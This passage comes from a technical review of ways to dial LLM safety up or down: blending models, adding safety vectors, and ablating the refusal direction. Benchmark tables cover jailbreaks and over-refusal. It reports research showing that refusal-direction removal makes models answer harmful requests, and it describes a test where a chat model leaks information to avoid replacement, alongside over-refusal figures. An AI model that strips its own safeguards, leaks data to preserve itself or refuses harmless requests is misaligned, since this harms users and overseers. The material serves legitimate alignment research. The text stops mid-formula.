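Liu and colleagues mixed the two released Zephyr models by weights and by outputs, in steps of 0.2 from λ = 0 to λ = 2, and had GPT-4 score the answers on MT-Bench. Weight mixing worked but performed worse than output mixing. Its advantage is that it runs one model, while output mixing runs two and so doubles the time and memory. The sweep did not include λ = 0.5, so it had no weight mixture to compare directly with the retrained model.

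The proof doesn't apply to weight mixtures, because a network's outputs don't generally change in proportion to its weights. In the earlier three-weight toy model, mixing outputs would give the correct 6x at every λ, but mixing weights did not. The two methods give similar outputs only if the logits change almost linearly along the path between the models, which is more likely when the models are close together.

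*Model soups* (2022) derives an approximation for the difference in loss between mixing weights and mixing outputs. One part depends on the curvature of the loss along the path between the original models. The other is small when those models give similar outputs or the weight-mixed model is confident. The approximation tracked the measured differences well, except for models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate. This suggests that weight mixing is a safer substitute for output mixing on the short path through preference training than on the longer path from base to chat.

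In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) compared mixing weights with mixing outputs in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks separately and reordered the units of one to match the other. The original networks were about 95.0% accurate, the best weight mixtures 95.2% and the output mixtures 95.8%. Even where the two methods had similar accuracy curves, the weight mixtures' predicted probabilities were much further from those of an equal output mixture than the other output mixtures' were. A chat model is trained from its base model, so the gap between the two methods may well be smaller for that pair, but similar accuracy would still be weak evidence of similar behaviour.

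A smooth path also does not show that a weight mixture matches a retrained model. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reports no sharp barriers between base and post-trained language models, or between smaller models distilled from them. Such mixtures can work well as language models and still refuse more or less often than a model retrained with penalty β/λ.

Researchers could test this by running weight and output mixtures on the same prompts and comparing their next-token probabilities. A weight mixture at λ = 0.5 might be closest to an output mixture at λ = 0.7. The weight mixture's coefficient would then be misleading, but the mixture could still correspond to a known penalty. If the weight mixture matched no output mixture, researchers would have little reason to treat it as a weakly aligned model.

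### Building the mixture into one model

*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) avoids storing two full models by adding one layer to a single model. The new layer is a copy of the model's first layer, placed in front of the original layers and initially set to pass its input through unchanged. Preference training then updates only this layer. When the model answers a prompt, it processes the text both with and without the new layer, and λ controls how the two sets of logits are mixed.

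Arena-Hard in the table below is a win rate on difficult user requests, as judged by another model. All scores are percentages.

| λ | Llama 3.1 8B: Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 8.3 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 30.5 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 29.8 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 50.8 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
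| 2 | 34.3 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 69.3 | 65.5 |

Knowledge scores barely change, but Qwen loses almost 17 points on maths. Mixing outputs is no more reliable than mixing weights at keeping capability fixed.

Qwen's MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation also changed, rising from 7.01 to 7.53 at λ = 0.5, then falling to 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contained only single-turn exchanges. When they first gave a Qwen model an extra round of instruction tuning on longer conversations, its second-turn score at λ = 2 was 7.06.

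*Flexible Realignment* uses the same design and reports that merging the two paths' activations in early layers, instead of their logits at the end, often made the model repeat outputs like "!!!!!". The paper doesn't give a failure rate. A plausible reason for the failures is that mixed activations still have to pass through many layers that never trained on such inputs, while mixed logits only need to be turned into probabilities. Weight mixing changes the calculations in every layer, so the coherence of its outputs also needs testing, although the Gemma mixtures seemed coherent.

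### Mixing in refusals from another model

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used output mixing to add refusals to models that lack them. Their method, ALIGNBEAM, mixes a small aligned model's next-token probabilities into the original model's for the first few tokens of an answer. It builds three possible openings this way, has the original model finish each one alone, and uses a judge model to pick the safest answer.

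The experiment mixed the outputs of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and an aligned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, over the first six tokens, and varied the aligned model's share. XSTest is a set of prompts that tests for excessive caution.

| Aligned model's share | Refusals of 687 harmful requests | Unwanted refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 16.6% | 6.7% |
| 0.10 | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 75.8% | 16.4% |
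| 0.50 | 91.0% | 24.4% |
| 0.75 | 90.4% | 24.0% |

About 80% of the rise in refusals comes by a share of 0.25, and nothing more comes after 0.5.

DeRa's theorem doesn't cover these mixtures because the aligned model comes from a different family, the mixing stops after six tokens, and the method averages probabilities instead of logits. Averaging probabilities makes refusals common at a much smaller share of the model that refuses more often. If one model refuses 1% of the time and the other 99%, giving the second a share of 0.25 produces about 25% refusals with averaged probabilities and 9% with DeRa's formula.

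It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from alignment. When the base version of Qwen replaced the chat version, refusals on AdvBench fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, still far above the unmodified model's 17.5%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the search over candidate answers, but the search without mixed steps reached only 30.4%, in a run with slightly different settings. The Qwen base model may itself have produced some of the refusals, since a newer base model from the same family refused 84.6% of the 687 requests without any help.

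The refusal rates come from matching stock phrases, a method that can fail badly. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama's chat model as the aligned model, a judge rated 99.6% of the AdvBench answers safe, while phrase matching found refusals in only 7.1%. The levelling-off in the sweep could therefore be partly due to how Qwen words its refusals.

### Fine-tuning an output mixture

An output mixture is two models, or two paths through one model, so researchers can't fine-tune it as a single ordinary network. They could train both models together through their mixed output, but there would be twice as many weights to change. The mixture's susceptibility might therefore be poor evidence of how susceptible a half-aligned model is.

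Distillation can avoid this by training one model to reproduce the mixture's next-token probabilities. *Flexible Realignment* distils mixtures of a small reasoning model and a version of it that further training had made more accurate and concise. Each student model needed only 200 training steps. The student for λ = 0.5 used 17% fewer tokens than the original, about half the 34% reduction in the further-trained version. At λ = 2 the reduction was 42%. The reduction therefore grew with λ, though these tests covered maths and answer length, not safety.

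A model that matches another's outputs perfectly might still not have the right susceptibility. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a model that had certain unwanted abilities to match the outputs of one that lacked them. The match was almost perfect, but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on the missing material, the copy learned it significantly faster. A copy that started from random weights did not learn it as quickly. Traces of the old abilities had apparently survived in the first copy's weights without affecting its outputs.

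The same could happen with alignment. Two half-aligned students, one starting from the instruction-tuned model and the other from the preference-trained model, might give the same answers but respond differently to harmful fine-tuning. Distilling the mixture into both starting models would reveal any such difference.

Retraining with a larger β avoids the problem because it produces a single model through ordinary training. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find promising penalty strengths and then retraining only at those. Researchers studying susceptibility could choose a few levels of refusal in the same way, then take retrained models and weight mixtures with matching refusal rates and fine-tune both on the same harmful data. If both kinds of model became misaligned to the same degree, researchers would have much better grounds for using weight mixtures, which take less compute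 to produce.

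## Adding and subtracting a safety vector

Mixing two models' weights or outputs blends all their differences, including skills and habits unrelated to safety. Adding or subtracting a narrower weight difference, called a safety vector, might change only safety. Researchers have built safety vectors in several ways, with very different side effects.

### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task arithmetic. Adding a task vector gives a model the skill learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting it should remove that skill.

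"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large, an early language model, less toxic. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on toxic online comments, then subtracted that copy's task vector from the original model. They used a classifier to check 1,000 texts from each model for toxicity, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles to check fluency. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones.

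| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtracting the vector removed five-sixths of the toxic texts and raised perplexity by only half a point. The random vector had no effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the change, not its size. The last model in the table has a perfect toxicity score only because it can no longer produce coherent text.

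### When a vector changes one behaviour and nothing else

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, give a condition for this kind of edit to work cleanly, which they call weight disentanglement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs, Dₜ, and these sets don't overlap. A model f with starting weights θ₀ is disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ sₜvₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; sₜvₜ)

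where each gₜ is zero for inputs outside Dₜ. For an input that belongs to one task, only that task's vector then affects the output. If safety met this condition, adding a safety vector would change the answers to harmful requests and leave all other answers as they were.

To measure how far real models depart from this, they added two task vectors at once and counted how often the model's prediction differed from its prediction with only the relevant vector. In CLIP, an image model, these differences were rare close to the original weights and became common when the vectors' coefficients exceeded 1. Randomly initialised networks did not have the property at all, so it seems to come from pretraining.

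Those experiments used tasks such as reading traffic signs and recognising satellite photos, whose inputs are easy to tell apart. Harmful and harmless requests can look much more alike. "How do I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question, but it shares most of its words with a request for help with violence. The condition requires a clean boundary between the two kinds of request, which is difficult to achieve through safety training.

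Even perfect disentanglement would not guarantee that equal increases in the strength s change safety by equal amounts, because gₜ can vary with s in any way. In the earlier three-weight toy model, using the ideal safety vector avoids the arithmetic errors, but the refusal rate follows the same uneven curve as when the whole models are mixed.

### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used a safety vector to repair chat models that had lost some of their refusals during ordinary fine-tuning. Preference training teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference between chat and base weights contains both. They therefore subtracted from the chat model a counterpart that had lost its safety but kept its general helpfulness:

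v_safe = θ_chat − θ_unsafe

Their method, RESTA, assumes that ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful task vector and also removes some unknown amount u of the safety vector:

θ_tuned = θ_chat + v_task − u·v_safe

Adding the safety vector back with strength s gives

θ_new = θ_chat + v_task − (u − s)·v_safe

The loss cancels if s equals u. Since u is unknown, Bhardwaj and colleagues used s = 0.5 in all their main tests. Fine-tuning may also damage safety through weight changes that are not a multiple of v_safe, and then no value of s would restore the model exactly.

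The RESTA experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned on five datasets, once by updating all the weights and once by training an adapter, a small add-on that limits how the weights can change. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to three sets of harmful questions that were not used to build the vector. RESTA cut the average share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The original chat model's share was about 1.5%.

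The result is slightly weaker than the headline figures. The 5.1% figure comes from a variant that also applies DARE, which zeroes a random part of the fine-tuning changes, while plain addition gave about 6.2%. For full fine-tuning, the paper's scores on the separate tasks average 10.9% before adding the safety vector and 2.0% after.

Task scores barely moved. Each cell in the last two columns gives the score before and after adding the vector, in percent.

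| Training data (test) | Original chat model | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (XCOPA) | 61.4 | 65.0 → 64.2 | 65.8 → 65.8 |
| Hindi (XNLI) | 35.6 | 41.5 → 40.6 | 43.2 → 43.0 |
| English (COPA) | 87.0 | 90.0 → 89.0 | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 11.6 | 15.9 → 14.6 | 18.3 → 17.7 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 22.7 | 26.4 → 26.4 | 31.4 → 31.8 |

However, these scores cover only the task each model was trained for, so a model tuned on maths could have lost some coding ability without lowering its score.

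The repair was also less complete in other languages. On Vietnamese versions of another set of harmful questions, the vector cut harmful answers from 53.6% to 27.4% in the models with adapters, compared with 10.2% for the original chat model.

### Adding the whole alignment vector

How much does it matter that RESTA's vector leaves out helpfulness? Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, left it in. Their method, MergeAlign, starts from a base model and adds two vectors, one for expertise in a field and one for everything that separates the chat model from the base model:

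θ_new = θ_base + v_domain + v_alignment

With Llama 3 8B models trained on medicine and finance, this worked very well:

| | Medicine: expert alone | Medicine: MergeAlign | Finance: expert alone | Finance: MergeAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to 659 hostile prompts | 29.7% | 98.3% | 53.0% | 97.9% |
| Average score in the field | 61.4 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 74.1 |

The averages were steady, but scores on individual tasks changed more. The finance model gained 9 points on judging the sentiment of financial news and lost 7 on answering questions about company reports. When Thakkar and colleagues tried the same method on a Qwen2.5 maths expert, both its safety and its maths got worse.

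MergeAlign makes an expert model safer with little compute, but it would be a poor way to vary alignment while holding capability fixed. Its vector includes instruction following and whatever else the model learned in post-training. Thakkar and colleagues also got worse results at strengths below 1, and an experiment that varies the amount of alignment depends on those intermediate strengths.

### Removing side effects from the vector

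RESTA's vector may also affect more than safety. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that such a vector has one part that restores refusals and another that suppresses general performance. They tested RESTA on newer models, and it had severe side effects on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows each model's task score, followed by its refusal rate on AdvBench.

| Fine-tuning task | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
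|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 86%, 4% | 69%, 51% | 85%, 100% |
| Sorting Yahoo questions by topic | 63%, 4% | 25%, 33% | 64%, 100% |
| Medical answers (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.44, 11% | 0.18, 91% | 0.42, 99% |

BLEU measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer. RESTA did much better on Qwen2.5-7B: the model refused at least 94% of the requests and lost 5 points or less on the two sorting tasks.

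LSSF tries to keep only the useful part of the vector. Zhou and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests, together with safe refusals, through the original chat model and recorded each layer's outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which these outputs vary most. If the columns of U are the top r directions, the purified vector for that layer is

v_pure = U·Uᵀ·v_safe

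This removes every part of the safety vector that writes to other directions.

To choose r, they calculate the share of the variation that each direction accounts for, pᵢ, and add up the entropy terms −pᵢ·log pᵢ until the sum passes a set share of the total entropy. Suppose three directions account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the variation. Their entropy terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first term is 31% of the total and the first two together are 71%, so a threshold of 50% would keep two directions. They keep more directions in layers where safety is spread across many.

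A second experiment separates refusal from capability more clearly. Zhou and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which made it refuse more but damaged some of its other abilities. They then added only the purified part of the resulting weight change to the original chat model.

| Model | AdvBench refusals | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
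| Original chat model | 87% | 69.1 | 82.8 | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Whole change | 98% | 69.1 | 81.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Purified change | 98% | 69.2 | 84.5 | 68.5 | 81.9 |

The full weight change cut the BBH reasoning score by 48 points but left the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, unchanged. This suggests that the training mostly changed how the model responds to instructions rather than its knowledge. The purified vector kept the extra refusals without the drop in reasoning score.

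This is good evidence that weight edits can separate refusal from capability. But the range is narrow, from 87% to 98%, and a study of susceptibility would need models that differ much more.

### Over-refusal

All these safety tests reward refusing. None of them penalises over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which typically happens when a request sounds dangerous.

Even an ideal safety vector can make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose that in the toy model, requests with a harm score above 0.5 are the harmful ones. At s = 0.5, the model refuses exactly those. At s = 1, it refuses everything above 0.25, which includes half of the harmless requests. Both models would score 100% on a test made up only of harmful requests, so the test would not show that the second is more cautious.

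Chawla and colleagues checked for excessive caution with XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests with alarming wording. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,319 harmless requests that leading models often refuse. General benchmarks can't measure excessive caution, because questions such as school maths problems don't sound dangerous.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to limit over-refusal by editing fewer weights. They scored channels in a model's feed-forward blocks, the parts that process each token separately, by how strongly they affect the choice between refusing and complying. They selected the top 15% to 20%, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights. Their refusal vector is the difference in weights between a copy of the model that refuses more and one that refuses less. Both copies differ from the original only in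 the selected channels.

They compared this vector with one that could change every channel of the same type and one limited to the lowest-scoring channels. The figures below are averages over five kinds of request, such as crime and hate.

| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
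| All channels | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |
| Top-scoring channels | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Lowest-scoring channels | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |

Kasliwal and colleagues stress the result for crime on Llama, where selecting channels cut refusals of harmless requests from 15.4% to 2.6% with little loss in refusals of harmful ones. Across all five categories, the advantage is much smaller. On Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring channels raised refusals of harmful requests almost as much as editing the top-scoring ones, so the top-scoring channels don't seem to be the only part of the network that can carry refusal.

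Capability held up fairly well in these two models. MMLU stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K within 2.5, but IFEval fell by up to 8.5 points.

The models refused few harmless requests partly because of how Kasliwal and colleagues chose the vector's strength. For each model and category, they tried strengths from 0.1 to 3 and kept one at which the model refused many harmful requests but fewer than 10% of harmless ones, or fewer than 15% for health and legal advice.

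The edits also affected refusals outside their own categories. The vector for crime raised Llama's refusals from 75% to 95% on SORRY-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of request. On average, 57% of the channels selected for either of two categories were selected for both, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Much of the vector therefore seems to control refusal in general.

### Subtracting the effect of a control text

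Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, purify the vector with a control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long statement of the values its models should have. The same process produced a second collection based on a handbook about careful work, with nothing about values. They trained an adapter on each collection and added the difference to a chat model:

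θ_new = θ_chat + s·(v_constitution − v_control)

Anything that both collections taught, such as a writing style, should cancel out. Neither collection contained harmful requests. The adapters were trained on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B and then applied to its chat version without further training.

All scores below are percentages. The adapters' scores are averages over three training runs at s = 1. Crescendo and ActorAttack are jailbreaks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns.

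| Measure | Chat model | Constitution adapter | With control subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo success | 99.2 | 88.6 | 75.3 |
| ActorAttack success | 95.0 | 77.0 | 58.8 |
| XSTest refusals | 5.0 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| OR-Bench-Hard refusals | 76.4 | 80.1 | 84.5 |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K | 96.2 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| BigCodeBench (coding) | 45.8 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| Tool use | 78.3 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

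Subtracting the control made the adapter considerably better at stopping jailbreaks but barely reduced its side effects. Over-refusal rose slightly, and the model still lost almost half its coding score. Some of that loss may be over-refusal, since Lowet and Kurzeja found that similar adapters trained directly on the chat model often refused coding tasks.

They found that subtracting the control adapter on its own also weakened the model's defences. This counts against the explanation that the gain arose simply because the control adapter weakens refusal and subtracting it reverses the effect. They think that training on any synthetic text of this kind pushes a model away from its usual behaviour, and that subtraction cancels the shared part of that shift.

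### Does a purer vector give a smoother dose?

The available curves are fairly smooth. As Bhardwaj and colleagues raised s to 1 for the model tuned on Chinese, its safety rose to the level of the original chat model, with little change in task performance. Lowet and Kurzeja tested strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 and found that as strength increased, the model steadily resisted more jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests.

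These results don't show that purity made the curves smooth, because averages over hundreds of varied requests can rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly on each one. A direct test would compare the curves from the original and purified versions of the same vector, added at the same series of strengths.

A smooth change in refusal also doesn't guarantee that capability stays fixed. Lowet and Kurzeja measured jailbreaks and over-refusal at each strength, but not capability, so an adapter at s = 0.5 might keep most of the model's coding ability or lose much of it.

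LSSF has two settings that control the strength of the edit, and increasing either one gradually raised refusals with little effect on the medical answers. However, both settings change the vector's direction as well as its size. Raising the entropy threshold adds new directions. The other setting scales up the leading directions more than the rest. It enters the formula twice, so a value of 2.5 multiplies the leading part by 6.25 and leaves the last part unchanged. Models at different settings have therefore received somewhat different edits, not just different amounts of the same edit.

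As with λ, the same strength s can have different effects with different vectors. Lowet and Kurzeja's three training runs used the same method and the same strength, yet the edited models refused 12%, 21% and 40% of the harmless XSTest requests.

RESTA's kind of vector is convenient for dose experiments because adding it in steps to the unsafe counterpart produces a series of mixtures of that model and the chat model, both of which can follow instructions. But the unsafe counterpart is a chat model that someone has deliberately made unsafe. If it proves easier to misalign, the reason might be that earlier damage rather than its lower level of alignment.

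### Is "safety" here more than refusal?

For RESTA, MergeAlign, LSSF and C-Δθ, safety means not giving harmful answers to harmful requests, which is only part of alignment.

In another test, Lowet and Kurzeja had the model work as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. The chat model leaked information in 39% of cases, compared with about 3% for the model with the constitutional adapter.

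A model that has become worse at using tools might leak less as a side effect. One control edit, which changed activations instead of weights, cut the tool-use score by 33 points and leaks by 24 points, though its training text contained nothing about values. The control weight adapter lowered the tool-use score by 10 points without reducing leaks, so worse tool use probably doesn't explain most of the constitutional adapter's effect.

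In another test, a second AI model played the user over several turns, and a judge scored the tested model's behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The constitutional adapter lowered the score for encouraging delusions from 8.6 to 4.3 and the score for giving in to users against better judgement from 7.0 to 3.6. It made little or no difference to unfaithful reasoning or self-preservation.

These improvements go beyond refusing harmful requests, but a general tendency to resist the user, without new values, may be enough to improve a model's results on several tests of alignment. When Lowet and Kurzeja instead added a simple refusal direction to the model's activations, the same two scores fell further, to 2.8 and 2.5, and leaks fell to 8%.

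## Removing the refusal direction

A refusal direction comes from the activations of a single finished model, so finding it doesn't take the extra training usually needed to build a safety vector, which is a difference between two sets of weights. Removing the direction from a chat model gives researchers a near-copy that refuses less but should still follow instructions. Comparing these two models could be cleaner than comparing a base model with a chat model, depending on what else the edit removes.

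### How the projection works

The refusal direction r is the difference between a model's average activations on refused and on answered requests, scaled to length 1. Full ablation removes everything that lies along r, but researchers could also remove only a share k of it:

x′ = x − k·r(r·x)

Here x is the list of activations, r·x is the size of its component along r, and k is the dose, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full ablation).

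Suppose a toy model has two activations, which average (4, 5) over refused requests and (1, 1) over answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). The model refuses whenever the component along r exceeds 3. A new harmful request produces the activations (5, 5).

| k | Activations | Component along r | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | 7 | Refuses |
| 0.25 | (3.95, 3.6) | 5.25 | Refuses |
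| 0.5 | (2.9, 2.2) | 3.5 | Refuses |
| 0.75 | (1.85, 0.8) | 1.75 | Answers |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | Answers |

As k increases, the component shrinks steadily, but the response switches from refusal to compliance only once, at k = 0.57. A request that started with a component of 4 would switch at k = 0.25. Because requests can switch at different values of k, the refusal rate over many requests could still fall gradually.

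The example also shows how ablation could cause side effects, with more damage possible when the directions an ability uses overlap more with r. If the model used the first activation for arithmetic, full ablation would cut that activation from 5 to 0.8. If it instead used 0.6 times the second activation minus 0.8 times the first, the result would be −1 at every dose, because that combination is at right angles to r.

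Full ablation also changes the model's activations on harmless requests. It moves the average for answered requests from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), and it moves the average for refused requests to the same point. Later layers then receive values that may be unusual for either kind of request.

Partial removal is harder to define in a real network, where many layers add to the same running total of activations. If researchers halve the component along r after every layer, only about 0.1% of what the first layer wrote remains ten layers later. If they instead halve what each layer writes along r, half of each contribution remains. The two methods agree at k = 1 but differ greatly at k = 0.5, so k is hard to interpret without the measured refusal rate.

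### The original finding

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Scores barely changed on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues identified the direction by its effects and noted that its meaning was unclear.

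Later research found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) identifies a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Adding any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but ablation left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal.

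The same degree of ablation also has different effects in different models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), full ablation cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model.

### Two capability checks that disagree

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, measured accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after removing the refusal direction from each model. They also removed a random direction as a control. The table gives each unedited model's score in percent, then the change after each edit in percentage points.

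| Model | Unedited score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The largest change is a drop of 2.1 points in Qwen3-32B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this could be noise or a small real loss.

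*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports larger losses in four reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The tests were AIME 2025 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (a harder successor to the BBH reasoning tasks). Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

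Those losses are relative, which makes the disagreement look bigger than it is. Qwen3-32B's drop of 2.1 points is a relative loss of 2.8%. A reasoning model that fell from 20% to 18% would lose about as many points, but its relative loss would be 10%.

The harder tests are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a model that solves 12 instead of 15 loses 20% of its score, but that difference of three problems is only about one standard error. The overall pattern is more convincing, because if ablation had no effect, scores would fall in ten or more of twelve comparisons only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the results are independent, but three of them come from each edited model.

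MMLU may be too easy a test to reveal this kind of damage. Nguyen and colleagues let the models write at most four tokens and took the first A, B, C or D as the answer. A long solution gives an edit many more chances to cause a mistake. If ablation added a 0.5% risk of a fatal error at each step, it would ruin 0.5% of one-step answers and about 22% of 50-step solutions.

The result for Gemma-3-12B supports this suspicion. Nguyen and colleagues could not find a clean refusal direction for this model, and they think the edit removed much of its ordinary behaviour along with refusal, yet its MMLU score rose by 0.1 points. The scoring also has problems, since Qwen3-14B scored 64.8% on these questions but 75.6% on another sample of 500. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the score may partly reflect how the software parsed the model's replies.

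Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, on harmful requests, the share of chains of thought that did not finish within the length limit rose from 0.5% to 2.7% in Qwen3-8B and from 2.4% to 4.1% in GPT-OSS-20B. Some got stuck in loops. If this also happened on maths problems, the models would lose marks for unfinished answers even where they had the necessary knowledge.

The two studies also removed different directions. For the capability tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged activations over the whole chain of thought, comparing requests the model refused with requests it answered. The reasoning before an answer often includes a plan for that answer, while the reasoning before a refusal may discuss policy instead. The difference between the two averages could therefore include planning, in which case removing it might well harm maths. These directions had little similarity to directions taken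 from the end of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also did not compare their results with those from removing a random direction, so the losses could come from any disturbance to a long calculation rather than from anything specific to refusal.

Both studies include Qwen3-8B, so it is a good model for settling their disagreement. Researchers could remove a prompt-based direction, a chain-of-thought direction and several random directions, each from a separate copy of the model, then run MMLU and the harder tests on every copy. The existing results suggest that ablation barely affects simple recall, but they give little reason to assume that it preserves long reasoning equally well.

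### What a random direction controls for

The random edits also looked harmless on MMLU, but they changed the models' behaviour in another test. Nguyen and colleagues made models continue from a harmful opening that the models had not written, then asked them whether they had meant to say it. They also asked this about the models' ordinary answers. The gap in the table is the percentage of ordinary answers that a model said it meant minus the percentage for answers with forced openings, in percentage points. The random column is an average over ten directions.

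| Model | Unedited | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing random directions produced more than half of the drop in four of the five models (last column of the table), so the table is weak evidence that models disown harmful text through the same mechanism that makes them refuse. Only Gemma-3-27B shows a clear contrast between the refusal direction and random ones. A fine-tuning experiment needs the same random-direction control, because ablation might change a model's susceptibility simply by disturbing its weights.

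A random direction is a weak control, however. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. The refusal direction may account for much more, so removing it could disturb the model more even if refusal had no special role. A stricter control would remove a meaningful direction that accounts for a similar share but is unrelated to safety.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) came closer to this in a study of political censorship, mostly in Chinese language models. Its controls included directions for sentiment and formality as well as random directions. Frank concludes from these controls that the drop in censorship was specific to the political direction.

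Frank also varied the strength of the edit, k, but only from 2 to 20. Even k = 2 reverses the component along the refusal direction without shrinking it, so these experiments pushed models away from refusal instead of removing part of it. The weaker settings left most refusals in place, and the strongest damaged coherence. Nguyen et al. and Yamaguchi et al. used full ablation, so none of these results shows whether strengths between 0 and 1 lower refusal smoothly, or whether they keep capability fixed.

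### Recognising harm and acting on it

A direction that separates refused requests from answered ones may also separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because models mostly refuse the harmful ones. Removing that direction might stop a model from refusing, from recognising harm, or both.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which passes information between words, and a feed-forward part. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 base models and their chat versions. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using what each part separately adds to the activations. The classifiers already worked on the base models and did not become systematically more accurate after post-training.

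For refusal, Weng and colleagues converted the activations at each point into scores for possible next words and calculated

refusal evidence = log(total weight of refusal words / total weight of compliance words)

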